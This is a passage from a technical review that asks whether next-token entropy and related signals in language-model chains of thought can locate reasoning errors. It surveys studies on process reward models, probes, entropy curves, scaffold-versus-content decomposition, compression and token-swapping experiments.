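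The share of correct flags falls further when some solutions contain no error. If 40 of 100 solutions are error-free and the detector flags five steps in every solution, only 30 of its 500 flags are right, or 6 per cent. The share is much lower when the detector flags individual tokens. In a chain of thought of 5,000 tokens, the top tenth is 500 tokens, and at most one of them is where the first error begins.

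Whether this matters depends on how the flags are used. If each flag triggers one more retry, a one-in-ten success rate may be acceptable. But if a training method penalises each flagged step as a mistake, it will penalise valid reasoning nine times out of ten.

### Step checkers and probes

The usual alternative to entropy and perplexity is a process reward model, a language model trained on labelled examples to score each step for correctness. ProcessBench measures how often such a checker finds the exact first error in a faulty solution and how often it passes a correct one. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two rates, so a checker can't score well by flagging every solution. When Zheng and colleagues introduced the benchmark in 2024, a 7-billion-parameter checker they had trained on human step labels averaged an F1 of 56.5. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model they only prompted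 to find the first error, averaged 87.9.

Both results are old, and Wei and colleagues reported an AUC instead of an F1 score, so an exact comparison isn't possible. Still, a signal that barely separates faulty steps from correct ones could not come close to either result. The advantage of entropy is that it takes little compute.

Wang and colleagues built a locator called PRO to trace a visible error back to its source. A language model applies their two checks to each block of reasoning. If a block passes the first check but fails the second, PRO splits it into smaller pieces and checks again. The earliest problem that remains is taken as the place where the error becomes visible. PRO then shortlists the steps that could have caused it and compares them, using rewritten versions as evidence. The team reports better results with PRO than with other verifiers on open-ended, medical and structured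 problems.

PRO can do this because it uses the text after a step as evidence about that step, and next-token entropy doesn't reflect that text. Someone analysing a finished solution could search backwards from a surge for its cause, but all the entropy studies above look for the signal at the error itself.

A model's internal state might hold more information than its output probabilities. Researchers test this with probes, which are small classifiers trained on the numbers a network computes internally as it reads or writes text. Subhnil and colleagues trained several probes to find the point of no return. Their baseline was a rule that ignored the content and always guessed a step a fixed fraction of the way through the solution. A guess counted as right if it was within two steps of the point of no return.

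The probe trained to point to that step did not beat the length rule in any of ten runs on 2,289 solutions by the 4-billion-parameter model. Two other probes predicted either success probabilities or the final result, and the team read off the step from those predictions. Each had two versions, one using internal states alone and one that also used five statistics of the next-token distribution, the same kind of measurement as entropy. On the same model's solutions, both versions of both probes did worse than the length rule with every random seed.

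This doesn't prove the information is absent. Averaging five of the pointing probes beat the length rule under one of two training settings. The target was also noisy, since the team estimated success probabilities from 4 to 16 rollouts at every second step. In about half of the solutions, the internal state recorded for the final step came from an earlier step.

Rollouts themselves worked much better. A search that tested an average of 6.6 prefixes per solution found the step to within two places 80 per cent of the time. That score overstates the method's accuracy, because the search used the same stored rollouts that had defined the correct location. The search also takes far more computation than reading off an entropy value.

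### The entropy curve of a whole solution

Entropy works better for telling whether a whole solution is right. Wei and colleagues plotted average step entropy from beginning to end for the same ProcessBench solutions on which their step-by-step test failed. In correct solutions it declined and finished lower than in incorrect ones, for all five models and all four sets of problems. The decline was weaker for the two Qwen3 models on two of the sets.

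The entropy of incorrect solutions changed differently across models. For three of the models it also fell, but less than it did for correct solutions. For the two Qwen3 models it stayed flat or rose slightly on the two hardest sets. Entropy that fails to fall is therefore a warning sign for some models, but for others the entropy of a wrong solution may just fall less.

The curves can differ even though the difference is too small to see in a single step, because averaging over hundreds of solutions removes the noise that hides it.

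*ERR+* looked at single tokens instead of steps and found that entropy fell more often and by larger amounts in correct solutions to AIME problems. But the total of all falls is also high in a solution with many surges in entropy, provided that each surge subsides. If entropy starts at 1 and ends at 0, for example, the falls add up to 1 plus the sum of all the rises. The total rewards a model for resolving uncertainty, but it doesn't distinguish a steady decline from a series of spikes.

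Both teams turned their curves into rewards for reinforcement learning. *ERR+* gives a bonus for falls in entropy, but only if the final answer is right. It states that a fall doesn't show that a step is correct. InfoDensity, the method of Wei and colleagues, also rewards only correct solutions. For each point in a solution, it takes the highest entropy from there to the end, and then it averages these values. A late surge lowers the reward because it raises the value at every earlier point. The method then adjusts the reward to favour shorter solutions.

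On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, InfoDensity raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 36.5 to 50.8 per cent and cut the average length from 11,100 tokens to 7,500. The trained model solved 27.6 per cent of the problems that the original had failed, and in nearly all of those cases the original had used up its 16,384 tokens without giving an answer. Training therefore mostly taught the model to answer before it ran out of tokens, so the gain is little evidence of whether the method can locate errors.

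#### Smoothness

The uniform information density hypothesis, from the study of human language, holds that speakers spread information evenly to avoid overloading the listener. Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, asked whether good chains of thought also spread information evenly. They measured evenness over the whole solution by the variance of step entropy, after rescaling each solution's values to run from 0 to 1. They measured smoothness from step to step by counting changes more than three standard deviations from the solution's average change.

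Correct solutions tended to be smooth from step to step but uneven overall, with high entropy early on and low entropy at the end. The team then had three models write five solutions to each problem and used these measures to choose one. This is how often the chosen solution was right on AIME 2025:

| Choice among five solutions | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
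| Average of all five | 40% | 33% | 67% |
| Lowest average entropy | 48% | 34% | 60% |
| Fewest abrupt jumps | 53% | 39% | 69% |
| Most abrupt jumps | 27% | 36% | 63% |

The difference is large for the Qwen-7B model. For the Llama model, the smoothest and the most abrupt solutions are both more accurate than average, which suggests that much of the variation is noise. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so each one accounts for more than three percentage points of accuracy. On MinervaMath, a larger set, choosing the smoothest solution improved accuracy by at most one point for any model. The measure also counts jumps without dividing by the number of steps, so it may partly favour shorter solutions.

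The team didn't check whether the abrupt jumps, which could mark breakpoints, coincided with errors. They found the text around entropy peaks hard to interpret. Words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often signal a change of direction, could be more common in correct solutions.

#### Two phases

The curves so far describe uncertainty about the next token. In *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) instead measured uncertainty about the final answer. After every step, they prompted the model for its final answer and averaged the entropy over the answer's tokens. On 100 problems from mathematics, science, coding and logic, they found that this uncertainty stayed high for a stretch, then dropped suddenly to a stable low level.

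The average curve exaggerates how sudden the change is, because the team aligned the solutions at each one's steepest fall in entropy before averaging them. Aligning any set of fluctuating curves this way produces a sharp drop, since even random noise has a steepest fall. The accuracy of the prompted answers is better evidence. It was below 20 per cent before the change and above 60 per cent after it.

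The change came about 30 to 34 per cent of the way through on easy problems and 52 to 56 per cent on hard ones. Solutions with an earlier change were more often right, with correlations between change point and accuracy of −0.45, −0.36 and −0.26 for the three models. Difficulty probably explains part of this correlation, since easy problems lead to both early changes and right answers.

The change point marks only where the model settles on an answer, right or wrong. If the answer is wrong, the mistake has usually happened by the time uncertainty drops, and may have happened well before.

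#### Steady decline

Zhao reported that solutions whose answer entropy never rises are more often correct, but that the total fall in entropy does not predict correctness. Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, preregistered the analysis plan and repeated the study with four models on the full GSM8K and MATH-500 test sets.

The first half of the finding held up. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model Zhao used, solutions with a steady decline were 9.6 percentage points more accurate on GSM8K and 27.5 points more accurate on MATH-500. The second half held only in some settings. The correlation between the total fall and correctness was −0.02 on GSM8K but 0.41 on MATH-500.

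Cochran also found that the entropy at the last step alone distinguished right from wrong solutions better than the steady-decline test did, for every combination of model and test set. This comparison somewhat favours last-step entropy, because Cochran marked each solution right or wrong by the majority answer among the same five samples used to calculate the final entropy.

Another weakness of the steady-decline test is that it estimates entropy from only five samples. Suppose that throughout a solution a model has a 90 per cent chance of giving one answer and a 10 per cent chance of giving another. Its uncertainty never changes, but sometimes all five samples will agree, and sometimes they will split four to one or three to two. Over five measurements, the estimated entropy will rise at least once in 82 per cent of solutions. If the chances are 99 and 1 per cent, only 18 per cent of solutions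 will show a rise. The test may therefore largely identify solutions in which the model was nearly certain all along.

The more often answer entropy is estimated, the more likely a false rise becomes. In Cochran's experiments, only about one in a hundred solutions by a model trained on long reasoning passed the steady-decline test. For such models, a rise in estimated answer entropy is too common to serve as a breakpoint.

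### Why predicting a wrong answer does not locate the error

A score can predict whether a solution is wrong without showing where the error is. Suppose every step has an entropy of 0.2 in a model's solutions to easy problems, which it gets right, and 0.6 in its solutions to hard problems, which it gets wrong. Entropy then predicts every failure, but it can't locate the error because it is the same at every step of a wrong solution.

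The same effect can appear in studies of single steps. If researchers pool steps from many solutions, the invalid steps all come from solutions with errors, while many of the valid ones come from solutions without any. In the imaginary example, that alone would make invalid steps look more uncertain than valid ones on average. Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing each error only with other steps of the same solution, or with its neighbours, as Zhu and colleagues did for the spike.

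Subhnil and colleagues measured both abilities on the same kind of data. One of their probes, trained to predict whether the final answer would be right, had an AUC of 0.81. A classifier using only eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked, did nearly as well, with AUCs of 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one.

The probe missed wrong solutions more often when they contained a point of no return. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rated 81 per cent of these solutions as more likely right than wrong at the final step, compared with 47 per cent of the wrong solutions that had stayed recoverable throughout. This general measure of confidence was thus more likely to overlook the failures that a locator would most need to find.

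The probe's predictions dipped at the point of no return compared with the solution's other steps. When the team compared that point only with steps at a similar position, the dip remained for the larger model, but they could no longer detect it for the smaller one, for which they had about a tenth as many solutions.

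## What raw token entropy mixes together

At the start of a sentence, a language model may be uncertain whether to use a linking word, whether that word should be "so" or "thus", and what the sentence should say. Token entropy combines these uncertainties into one number, which may partly explain why entropy peaks so often miss the error.

### Three choices in one number

In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, Papamichalis and Ruane (2026) separate the three choices by dividing the vocabulary into two blocks. The scaffold block holds linking words such as "wait", "so" and "however", along with punctuation and formatting, and the content block holds everything else. Their standard list has 71 connectives and leaves out operators such as + and =, because these are part of the calculation.

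If s is the total probability of the scaffold tokens at a position, then

H = H_b(s) + s·H_S + (1 − s)·H_C

The first term, H_b(s) = −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s), is the uncertainty about whether the next token will be scaffold or content. It is zero when the model is sure and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when s is one half. H_S is the entropy over the scaffold tokens after rescaling their probabilities to add up to one, so it measures uncertainty about which connective to write. H_C is the corresponding entropy for the content tokens. The sum weights H_S and H_C by the total probability of the tokens each one covers. This standard identity from information theory holds exactly for any division of the vocabulary.

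The first position in the toy sum of 3 and 4 had an entropy of 1.11, with "so" and "then" together taking 80 per cent of the probability. Of the 1.11, 0.50 comes from uncertainty about whether to write a connective, 0.50 from which connective to write, and only 0.11 from which digit to write.

Raw entropy can therefore rank positions in the wrong order. This example simplifies one from the paper, with H_S at 1.5 in the first row and 0 in the second:

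| Position | s | H_b(s) | s·H_S | (1 − s)·H_C | Raw entropy H | Content entropy H_C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a sentence | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 1.48 | 0.08 |
| Middle of a calculation | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.31 | 1.41 | 1.34 |

Raw entropy is higher at the start of the sentence, where the content is nearly certain and only the wording that introduces it is uncertain. In the middle of the calculation, the model's uncertainty is equivalent to almost four equally likely continuations. A method that retried from the position with higher raw entropy would mostly sample a different connective. Papamichalis and Ruane prove that the top fifth of positions by raw entropy and the top fifth by content entropy can have no positions in common.

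Changing the temperature can reverse which of two positions has the higher entropy. Suppose three tokens are possible, with raw scores of 0, 0 and 1 at one position and 0, 2 and 2 at another. At T = 1 the first position has the higher entropy (0.98 against 0.89), but at T = 0.5 the second does (0.74 against 0.67). Two researchers who score the same text at different temperatures may therefore find entropy peaks at different positions.

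### How much of the entropy is scaffolding

Papamichalis and Ruane measured thirteen models of up to 3 billion parameters in 23 configurations, which varied the model, the problems, the word list and whether the model was reading reference solutions or writing its own. They took the fifth of positions with the highest raw entropy and called a position scaffold-driven if the first two terms of the identity together exceeded the third. These are some of the results for GSM8K with the standard list:

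| Model | Text | Scaffold-driven share of the top fifth | Overlap with the top fifth by content entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Reference solutions | 0% | 69% |
| Pythia-1.4B | Reference solutions | 3% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reference solutions | 21% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Reference solutions | 28% | 59% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Reference solutions | 41% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Its own solutions | 35% | 16% |
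| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Its own solutions | 35% | 57% |

Across all configurations with this list, the share was 26 to 41 per cent in models trained on mathematics or distilled from a reasoning model, and 0 to 3 per cent in GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of general-purpose models. But a high share doesn't require mathematical training, since general Qwen2.5 models reached 33 to 35 per cent when they wrote their own solutions.

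The percentages also depend heavily on the word list. Adding 81 function words, such as articles and prepositions, raised the share in Pythia-410M from 0.4 to 28.9 per cent. The figures are therefore useful for comparing models under the same list, but they don't show that a fixed proportion of entropy comes only from wording.

When the distilled model wrote its own GSM8K solutions, the choice of content still made up most of the average entropy, at 62 per cent. The choice between scaffold and content made up 20 per cent, and the choice of connective 18 per cent. The content share includes some differences in wording, because "compute" and "calculate" both count as content.

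Ranking positions by H_C alone creates a different problem, because H_C doesn't reflect how likely the model is to write any content there. If a model gives a comma 99 per cent probability, H_C could still be 3 nats, although this adds only 0.03 nats to the total entropy. Papamichalis and Ruane predicted that content entropy would vary less from position to position than raw entropy, but in the reasoning models that wrote their own solutions, its variance was two to four times as large. They suggest using the entropy of the next content token the model will write, however many connectives come first, which requires short rollouts to measure.

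### When a connective carries the strategy

The choice of connective can matter a great deal, because "wait" or "alternatively" may begin a new approach. Suppose that in the problem 25 × 16 − 25 × 12 the model writes "First" before computing the two products (60 per cent of the time) and "Notice" before taking out the factor 25 (40 per cent). Both words are on the scaffold list, so all 0.67 nats at this position count as scaffold entropy, and someone who looked only at content entropy would miss the choice. Yet it moves the success probability from 43 per cent to 5 per cent if the model writes "First" and to 100 per cent if it writes "Notice".

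Papamichalis and Ruane accept the objection and work out how much connectives could matter. If the text without its connectives still determines the final answer, then

answer entropy ≤ Σ E[ H_b(s) + (1 − s)·H_C ] + Λ

The sum runs over all positions in the solution. Λ, called leakage, is the amount of information about which connectives were used that passes into the later text. It lies between zero and the total of s·H_S. If the later text depends only on where connectives appear and not on which ones they are, Λ is zero and the choice of connective adds nothing to the variety of answers. In the "First" or "Notice" example, Λ is 0.67, which is all of the scaffold entropy.

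No method yet exists for estimating Λ in a real model, but a test exists for whether it is above zero. Papamichalis and Ruane measured the mutual information between a connective and the first content token after it, and found 0.81 nats (interval 0.76 to 0.85) in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Connectives in that model influence what follows, so a detector that discarded their entropy would lose information.

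That influence may not extend to the answer. "The" and "I" count as content under the standard list, and words such as "because" and "let" tend to be followed by different words however the problem is solved, so some of the 0.81 nats may reflect grammar. Testing whether connectives change answers requires replacing them and comparing the results.

### Planning words and unlikely words

Another way to find out what high-entropy tokens do is to identify planning language first and then check its entropy. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. These groups typically contain phrases like "Let's try a different approach". The paper counted every token in such a phrase as planning and all other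 tokens as execution.

Most planning tokens were among the 30 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10 per cent of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. The team attributes many of the others to variations in phrasing or calculation that don't change the line of reasoning.

The low figure partly reflects how rare planning tokens are. If they make up 4 per cent of the text, and 60 per cent of them have high entropy compared with 30 per cent of all tokens, they account for only 8 per cent of the high-entropy tokens despite being twice as likely as the average token to have high entropy. The definition of planning tokens also favours stock phrases, so a phrase specific to one problem, such as "take out the factor 25", would probably count as execution even if it decided the outcome.

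*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares the 1 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy and the 1 per cent with the lowest probability in solutions that Qwen3-14B-Base wrote at the start of reinforcement learning. Common high-entropy tokens included "sqrt", "times" and line breaks. The low-probability tokens included "But", "Wait", "Perhaps" and "Alternatively", which often mark a change of direction.

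This differs from what Wang, Yu and colleagues reported for Qwen3-8B, where connectives such as "wait" and "thus" dominated the high-entropy tokens. This may be because a base model is less likely to use these words than a model already trained to reason, so they have high surprisal when they appear. Huang and colleagues' evidence is also informal, since it consists of word clouds.

A "Wait" with a probability of 3 per cent can change the course of a solution even if the model was otherwise fairly sure what to write. But junk, such as stray line breaks, can also have a low probability. The team's training method protects unlikely tokens from excessive penalties, except those less than 2 per cent as likely as the model's first choice, which it treats as noise. The mistaken "8" in the toy sum would not be protected, because it has a probability of 1 per cent, against 97 per cent for "7".

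When the team applied the same protection to the highest-entropy tokens instead, accuracy didn't improve, and entropy collapsed after an initial spike. So the two signals select different tokens, and low probability was the better way to choose which ones to protect. The experiment didn't test whether either signal finds errors.

Training can also make changes of direction so routine that words like "wait" and "however" no longer produce a spike in entropy or perplexity. After 256 steps of ordinary GRPO training, these words appeared mainly where entropy was low and the model gave them high probability.

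### Whether the answer depends on high-entropy text

Several methods for shortening chains of thought assume that entropy shows which parts matter. One study reported that removing 80 per cent of a model's low-entropy steps did not make it less accurate. In *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models*, Candussio, Scalena and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption by comparing entropy-based selection with random deletion. Six models from three families wrote full solutions. The team then kept only some of the sentences, gave the shortened text back to the model and made it answer immediately.

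Keeping the high-entropy or low-entropy sentences did not reliably work better than keeping random ones. On AIME 2025, keeping the high-entropy sentences was worse than random for all six models. With gpt-oss-20b, when the team removed half or more of the text, random selection preserved 78 to 90 per cent of the original accuracy, high-entropy selection 60 to 89 per cent and low-entropy selection 40 to 79 per cent.

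Selecting single tokens gave a different result. Keeping low-entropy tokens beat random selection on mathematics for most levels of compression, but not on other subjects. The team suspected that the reason was numbers, because a model that expects a digit has few options and digits therefore tend to have low entropy. To test this, they also selected only numbers, and low-entropy tokens without numbers. Scattered tokens are hard to read, so they ran a second version in which each kept token retained the internal activations it had in the full text. This is how much of the text each selection needed to reach 90 per cent of full accuracy on AIME 2025, averaged over the six models:

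| Tokens kept | Text alone | With the original activations |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Never reached it | 9% |
| Lowest entropy | 47% | 22% |
| Random | 73% | 32% |
| Lowest entropy, without numbers | Never reached it | 70% |
| Highest entropy | 93% | 78% |

With the original activations, numbers account for the whole advantage of low-entropy tokens. With only the text, the case is weaker, because low-entropy tokens did better than either numbers or non-numbers. Activations carry information from everything the model had read up to that point, so the 9 per cent figure doesn't mean that bare numbers are enough to recover the answer.

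Repeated answers are another complication. Chains of thought often state the final answer several times, so a selection can succeed just by keeping one of those statements. Papamichalis and Ruane tested this by deleting every exact repetition of the correct answer, along with the last sentence, before shortening the text. Here are the results for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on GSM8K when they kept half of the tokens:

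| Tokens kept | Accuracy | Accuracy with repeated answers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest surprisal | 20.2% | 8.3% |
| Highest surprisal among content tokens | 52.0% | 12.0% |
| Random, scattered | 38.7% | 12.4% |
| Random, one continuous block | 61.6% | 40.5% |
| The last half | 75.1% | 39.1% |
| The whole text | 75.5% | 41.2% |

In the original version, selecting tokens by entropy gave almost the same results as selecting them by surprisal. Separating content from scaffolding looked like a large improvement before the answers were deleted. Deleting them removed most of that gain at this level of compression, although a gain of 25 points remained when three-quarters of the tokens were kept. Without the answers, no method of scoring individual tokens beat a random continuous block in any of the five settings tested. The deletion rule was crude, since it missed paraphrased answers and removed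 some real reasoning in the last sentence.

These experiments test whether a model needs a piece of text to reach its answer, not whether it made a choice there. For example, once the model has written out both products, the sentence announcing that method is redundant, even though choosing the method was decisive. The results still count against the idea that high-entropy text holds most of a solution's substance.

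Papamichalis and Ruane also tested the distinction in training and found no clear effect. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a bonus for raw entropy, a bonus for content entropy or no bonus. The model solved 43 per cent of problems at least once in eight tries with the raw-entropy bonus, 38 per cent with the content-entropy bonus and 40 per cent with no bonus, and these differences were within the noise. They used six other runs to look for which part of entropy falls during training, but total entropy fell by only 0.05 nats. These tests were weak because the models usually got every solution in a group wrong. When that happens, GRPO gives every token zero credit, which leaves an entropy method little to redirect.

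### Averaging over a short window

*ARES*, a method for training models that reason about text and images, replaces the entropy of a single token with the average over the next w tokens:

H(t, w) = (1/w) Σ H(j), for j from t to t + w − 1

Averaging entropy over a window of tokens is meant to separate a choice between synonyms, which should cause one brief spike, from real indecision, which should last for several words. For example, four tokens with entropies of 1.48, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 average 0.45, while four with 0.7, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6 average 0.68, so the second group scores higher even though the first contains the highest single value.

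In the team's test, averaging entropy over a window of tokens identified "reasoning-critical" tokens better than single-token entropy did. Windows of four to eight tokens worked best, while windows of 16 to 32 diluted the signal with predictable words. But a reasoning-critical token need not be near an error. Jiang and colleagues did compare their 15-token average with labelled root errors, and its AUC was only 0.64.

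Averaging also hides a decisive choice if the text after it is predictable. Choosing between the two methods for 25 × 16 − 25 × 12 has an entropy of 0.67, but if the model is sure of the next three tokens, the four-token average is only 0.17. A long stretch of commentary that could be worded in many ways can keep the average high even when the wording doesn't affect the answer.

A high window average also meant different things on easy and hard problems. On easy problems, correct solutions contained fewer high-entropy tokens than wrong ones, but on hard problems they contained more. Correct solutions to hard problems were also longer, which partly explains their higher count. Even so, a detector that treated every uncertain stretch as a warning would tend to flag successful attempts at hard problems more often than failed ones.

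## Experiments that resample or replace uncertain tokens

Labelled solutions show where the errors are, but to find out whether a solution would have ended differently if the model had written something else, researchers have to change the text and let the model continue from there.

### Measuring the effect of one step

Researchers use rollouts to estimate the probability of success just before and just after a token or step. The difference estimates how much that token or step changed the probability. Zhu and colleagues restarted failed solutions only from the last valid step, so they had no second starting point for comparison.

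The earlier problem, 25 × 16 − 25 × 12, shows what 20 rollouts at each point can detect. Before the model chooses a method at step 2, its success probability is 43 per cent, so about nine rollouts succeed, and the standard error of the estimated probability is 11 percentage points. After it decides to compute the two products, the probability is 5 per cent, so about one succeeds. Twenty rollouts will usually detect this drop of 38 points, which has a standard error of 12. The false product at step 3 then lowers the success probability from 5 per cent to zero. If none of the 20 rollouts from before that step succeed, which has a 36 per cent chance of happening, the actual error appears to change nothing.

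Sampling noise also produces false alarms. If the success probability stays at 50 per cent throughout, two estimates from 20 rollouts each will still differ by more than 30 points about 4 per cent of the time. A 40-step solution would therefore show, on average, one or two large turning points that don't exist.

More rollouts reduce the error but take more compute. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) sampled 100 rollouts for each sentence of solutions that averaged 144 sentences and 4,200 tokens. If a typical rollout is half as long as the full solution, this requires about 30 million tokens per solution, or 7,000 times the length of the original.

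Resampling also tends to miss mistakes the model nearly always makes. At step 3 the model writes the incorrect 325 in 19 of 20 rollouts, so resampling mostly compares the error with itself. The alternative is to replace the token with a specific one, which requires a way to choose it.

### The high-entropy fifth of tokens

The idea that high-entropy tokens are forks comes largely from Wang, Yu and colleagues, who tested it in two ways. In the first test, Qwen3-8B worked on AIME problems with one temperature at the 20% of positions with the highest entropy (above 0.672) and another everywhere else. Lowering the temperature at the high-entropy positions hurt accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the high-entropy positions worked much better than raising it elsewhere, because raising it elsewhere could make the model write nonsense.

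Some of this asymmetry is arithmetic. Suppose a low-entropy position gives one token 99 per cent of the probability and spreads the rest evenly over 1,000 others. At T = 0.5 that token becomes almost certain, which changes little. At T = 2 its probability falls to 24 per cent, and the model picks one of the unlikely tokens about three times out of four. The loss of accuracy from lowering the temperature at uncertain positions is better evidence that those positions matter, but the test altered a fifth of all tokens at once, so it can't show which ones mattered.

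The second test was in training. The team used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and updated the model only at the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. Accuracy is the average of 16 attempts per problem:

| Base model | AIME 2024, all tokens | AIME 2024, top fifth | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% | 34.6% | 25.4% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2% | 50.4% | 38.1% | 42.9% |
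| Qwen3-32B | 55.8% | 63.5% | 45.6% | 56.7% |

Training only on the other four-fifths made the 8B model much worse. The gains in the larger models came with longer solutions, up from 5,800 to 7,200 tokens on average for the 32B model across six benchmarks. Training on the top fifth again did better with Llama-3.1-8B, but the team found this result less convincing because both versions scored so low.

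The update to a written token's raw score is proportional to 1 − p(token), so a token with a probability of 99.9 per cent contributes almost nothing. This helps explain how a model can learn from a fifth of its tokens. Improbable tokens at low-entropy positions are the exception, because their updates would be large. One example is the stray "8" from the toy sum, which this training would skip because the entropy there is only 0.17. It would also skip the false product 325, where the entropy is 0.20, but would just include the choice of method at step 2, where it is 0.673. A model trained this way could learn to take out the factor 25 more often without ever being corrected on 25 × 12. Higher accuracy is therefore evidence that some of the tokens used are worth training on, but it is only weak evidence of where the mistakes were.

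Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Is Not Enough*, compared training on the highest-entropy fifth of tokens with training on a random fifth, which Wang, Yu and colleagues had not done. The original finding held up in mathematics, where training on the top 10 or 20 per cent beat both random tokens and all tokens on AIME 2024. It did not hold up on problems with images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 56.5 per cent on seven benchmarks after training on the top fifth and 57.1 per cent after training on all tokens, and high-entropy tokens were barely better than random ones. To find out why, the team added noise to the image and recorded which next-token distributions changed most. The high-entropy fifth contained only 59 per cent of the tokens that depended most on the image, because the image often makes a model more confident.

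Other work uses more than entropy alone. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) selects training tokens by a measure of distributional deviation, and in a 1.5-billion-parameter model the selected tokens were split almost evenly between high and low entropy. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) scores a token's surprisal relative to the entropy at its position. If the score were simply surprisal divided by entropy, the word "so" in the toy sum would score 0.5 and the stray "8" about 27, so such a score can pick out a slip that entropy misses.

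A token can also be valuable in training without having much effect on the answer. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reports that replacing high-entropy tokens near the beginning of a solution changed accuracy, while replacing those near the end had little effect. Yet the tokens near the end mattered more for reinforcement learning.

### Letting a better model choose the token

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, intervened in the text directly. They paired each base model with a "teacher", a version of the same model after reinforcement learning. The base model solved MATH-500 problems by always writing its most likely token. In the four pairs, the teacher ranked a different token as most likely at only 1 to 4 per cent of positions. At these positions, the teacher's top token was usually the base model's second or third most likely, and the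 base model's entropy was 8 to 13 times as high as elsewhere.

When the team substituted the teacher's token at every disagreement, the base model matched the teacher's accuracy exactly. This was inevitable, because if both models always write their top token, replacing every token where they differ reproduces the teacher's own text. Substituting a random alternative at the same positions brought no gain, which shows that the choice of token matters but doesn't test whether the choice of position does.

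The more informative experiment used the teacher's token wherever the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2, whether or not the two models disagreed. The teacher supplied 1.2 to 8.3 per cent of tokens. This recovered the whole gain from reinforcement learning in one 7B pair and nearly all of it in another, and substantially improved the remaining two. The result was not guaranteed, because the teacher supplied no tokens where the base model was confident.

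The team did not try consulting the teacher at random positions. Doing so would almost certainly have failed, since the two models agree nearly everywhere and a random substitution would rarely change a word. A harder test would be a comparison with another signal that is easy to compute, such as the probability of the top token.

The experiment shows where better choices improve the results, which need not be where the errors are. The teacher may help by picking a better method when nothing has gone wrong yet, or by putting the answer in the expected format. The threshold is also high for finding forks. A choice between two tokens has an entropy of at most 0.69, so in the worked example the team's rule would consult the teacher only about the opening sentence. The rule may work better in real text, where the probability at a position is split among several wordings of each option, which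 raises the entropy.

Akgül and colleagues then trained models only at high-entropy positions, using about 1,000 solutions to 50 problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on MATH-500 rose from 29.8 to 50.2 per cent, compared with 49.6 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning. Their ablations varied the threshold but did not include training at random positions.

#### Choosing positions by disagreement

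In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team chose the positions by how much the two models' distributions differed, and swapped tokens in both directions. The base model was Qwen2.5-32B, and the two trained versions came from DAPO and from SimpleRL, a more conservative recipe based on GRPO. These are the results on AIME 2024:

| Trained version | Swap | Tokens changed per solution | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
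|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Its tokens into the base model's text | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | Over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base tokens into its text | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Its tokens into the base model's text | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| DAPO | Base tokens into its text | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |

Here too, a model that takes enough tokens from another model must end up behaving like it. The experiment shows how many swaps this takes, and that accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased. The gain came from many small decisions rather than at a single turning point.

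SimpleRL differed from the base model mostly at high-entropy positions, while DAPO also differed at many positions where the base model was confident. The pair in which Akgül and colleagues recovered the whole gain used a SimpleRL teacher, which may have favoured their entropy rule. The rule would probably miss more of the gain from a DAPO teacher.

The team describes the base tokens that ruined the trained models' solutions as mostly plausible, and sometimes interchangeable to a human reader. That makes it harder to tell a fork from a change of wording, because a word that means the same to a person may still change how a model's reasoning continues. The evidence comes from dozens of swaps together, so it doesn't show that any one synonym decided an answer.

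### Which sentences change the answer

*Thought Anchors* measures how each sentence affects the final answer, without using entropy to choose positions. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues took ten MATH problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved 25% to 75% of the time, with one right and one wrong solution to each. For every sentence in these solutions, they compared the final answers of rollouts that kept the sentence with those of rollouts that replaced it. They counted a replacement only if its meaning differed enough from the original's, which they judged by comparing the vectors an embedding model produced for the two sentences.

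Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or backtracked changed the answers more than sentences that recalled a fact or did a calculation. When the team instead made the model answer immediately after each sentence, calculations had the largest effect. Both results make sense if the plan determines which calculation follows. The calculation supplies the answer, but the model would have done it in almost any rollout.

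However, the filter on meaning may hide some calculation errors. An embedding model would probably rate "25 × 12 = 325" and "25 × 12 = 300" as nearly identical, since they differ by only one number. The comparison would then leave out the replacement that corrects the solution.

If plans are the sentences that matter most, entropy is a poor guide to them, because so few high-entropy tokens belong to a plan.

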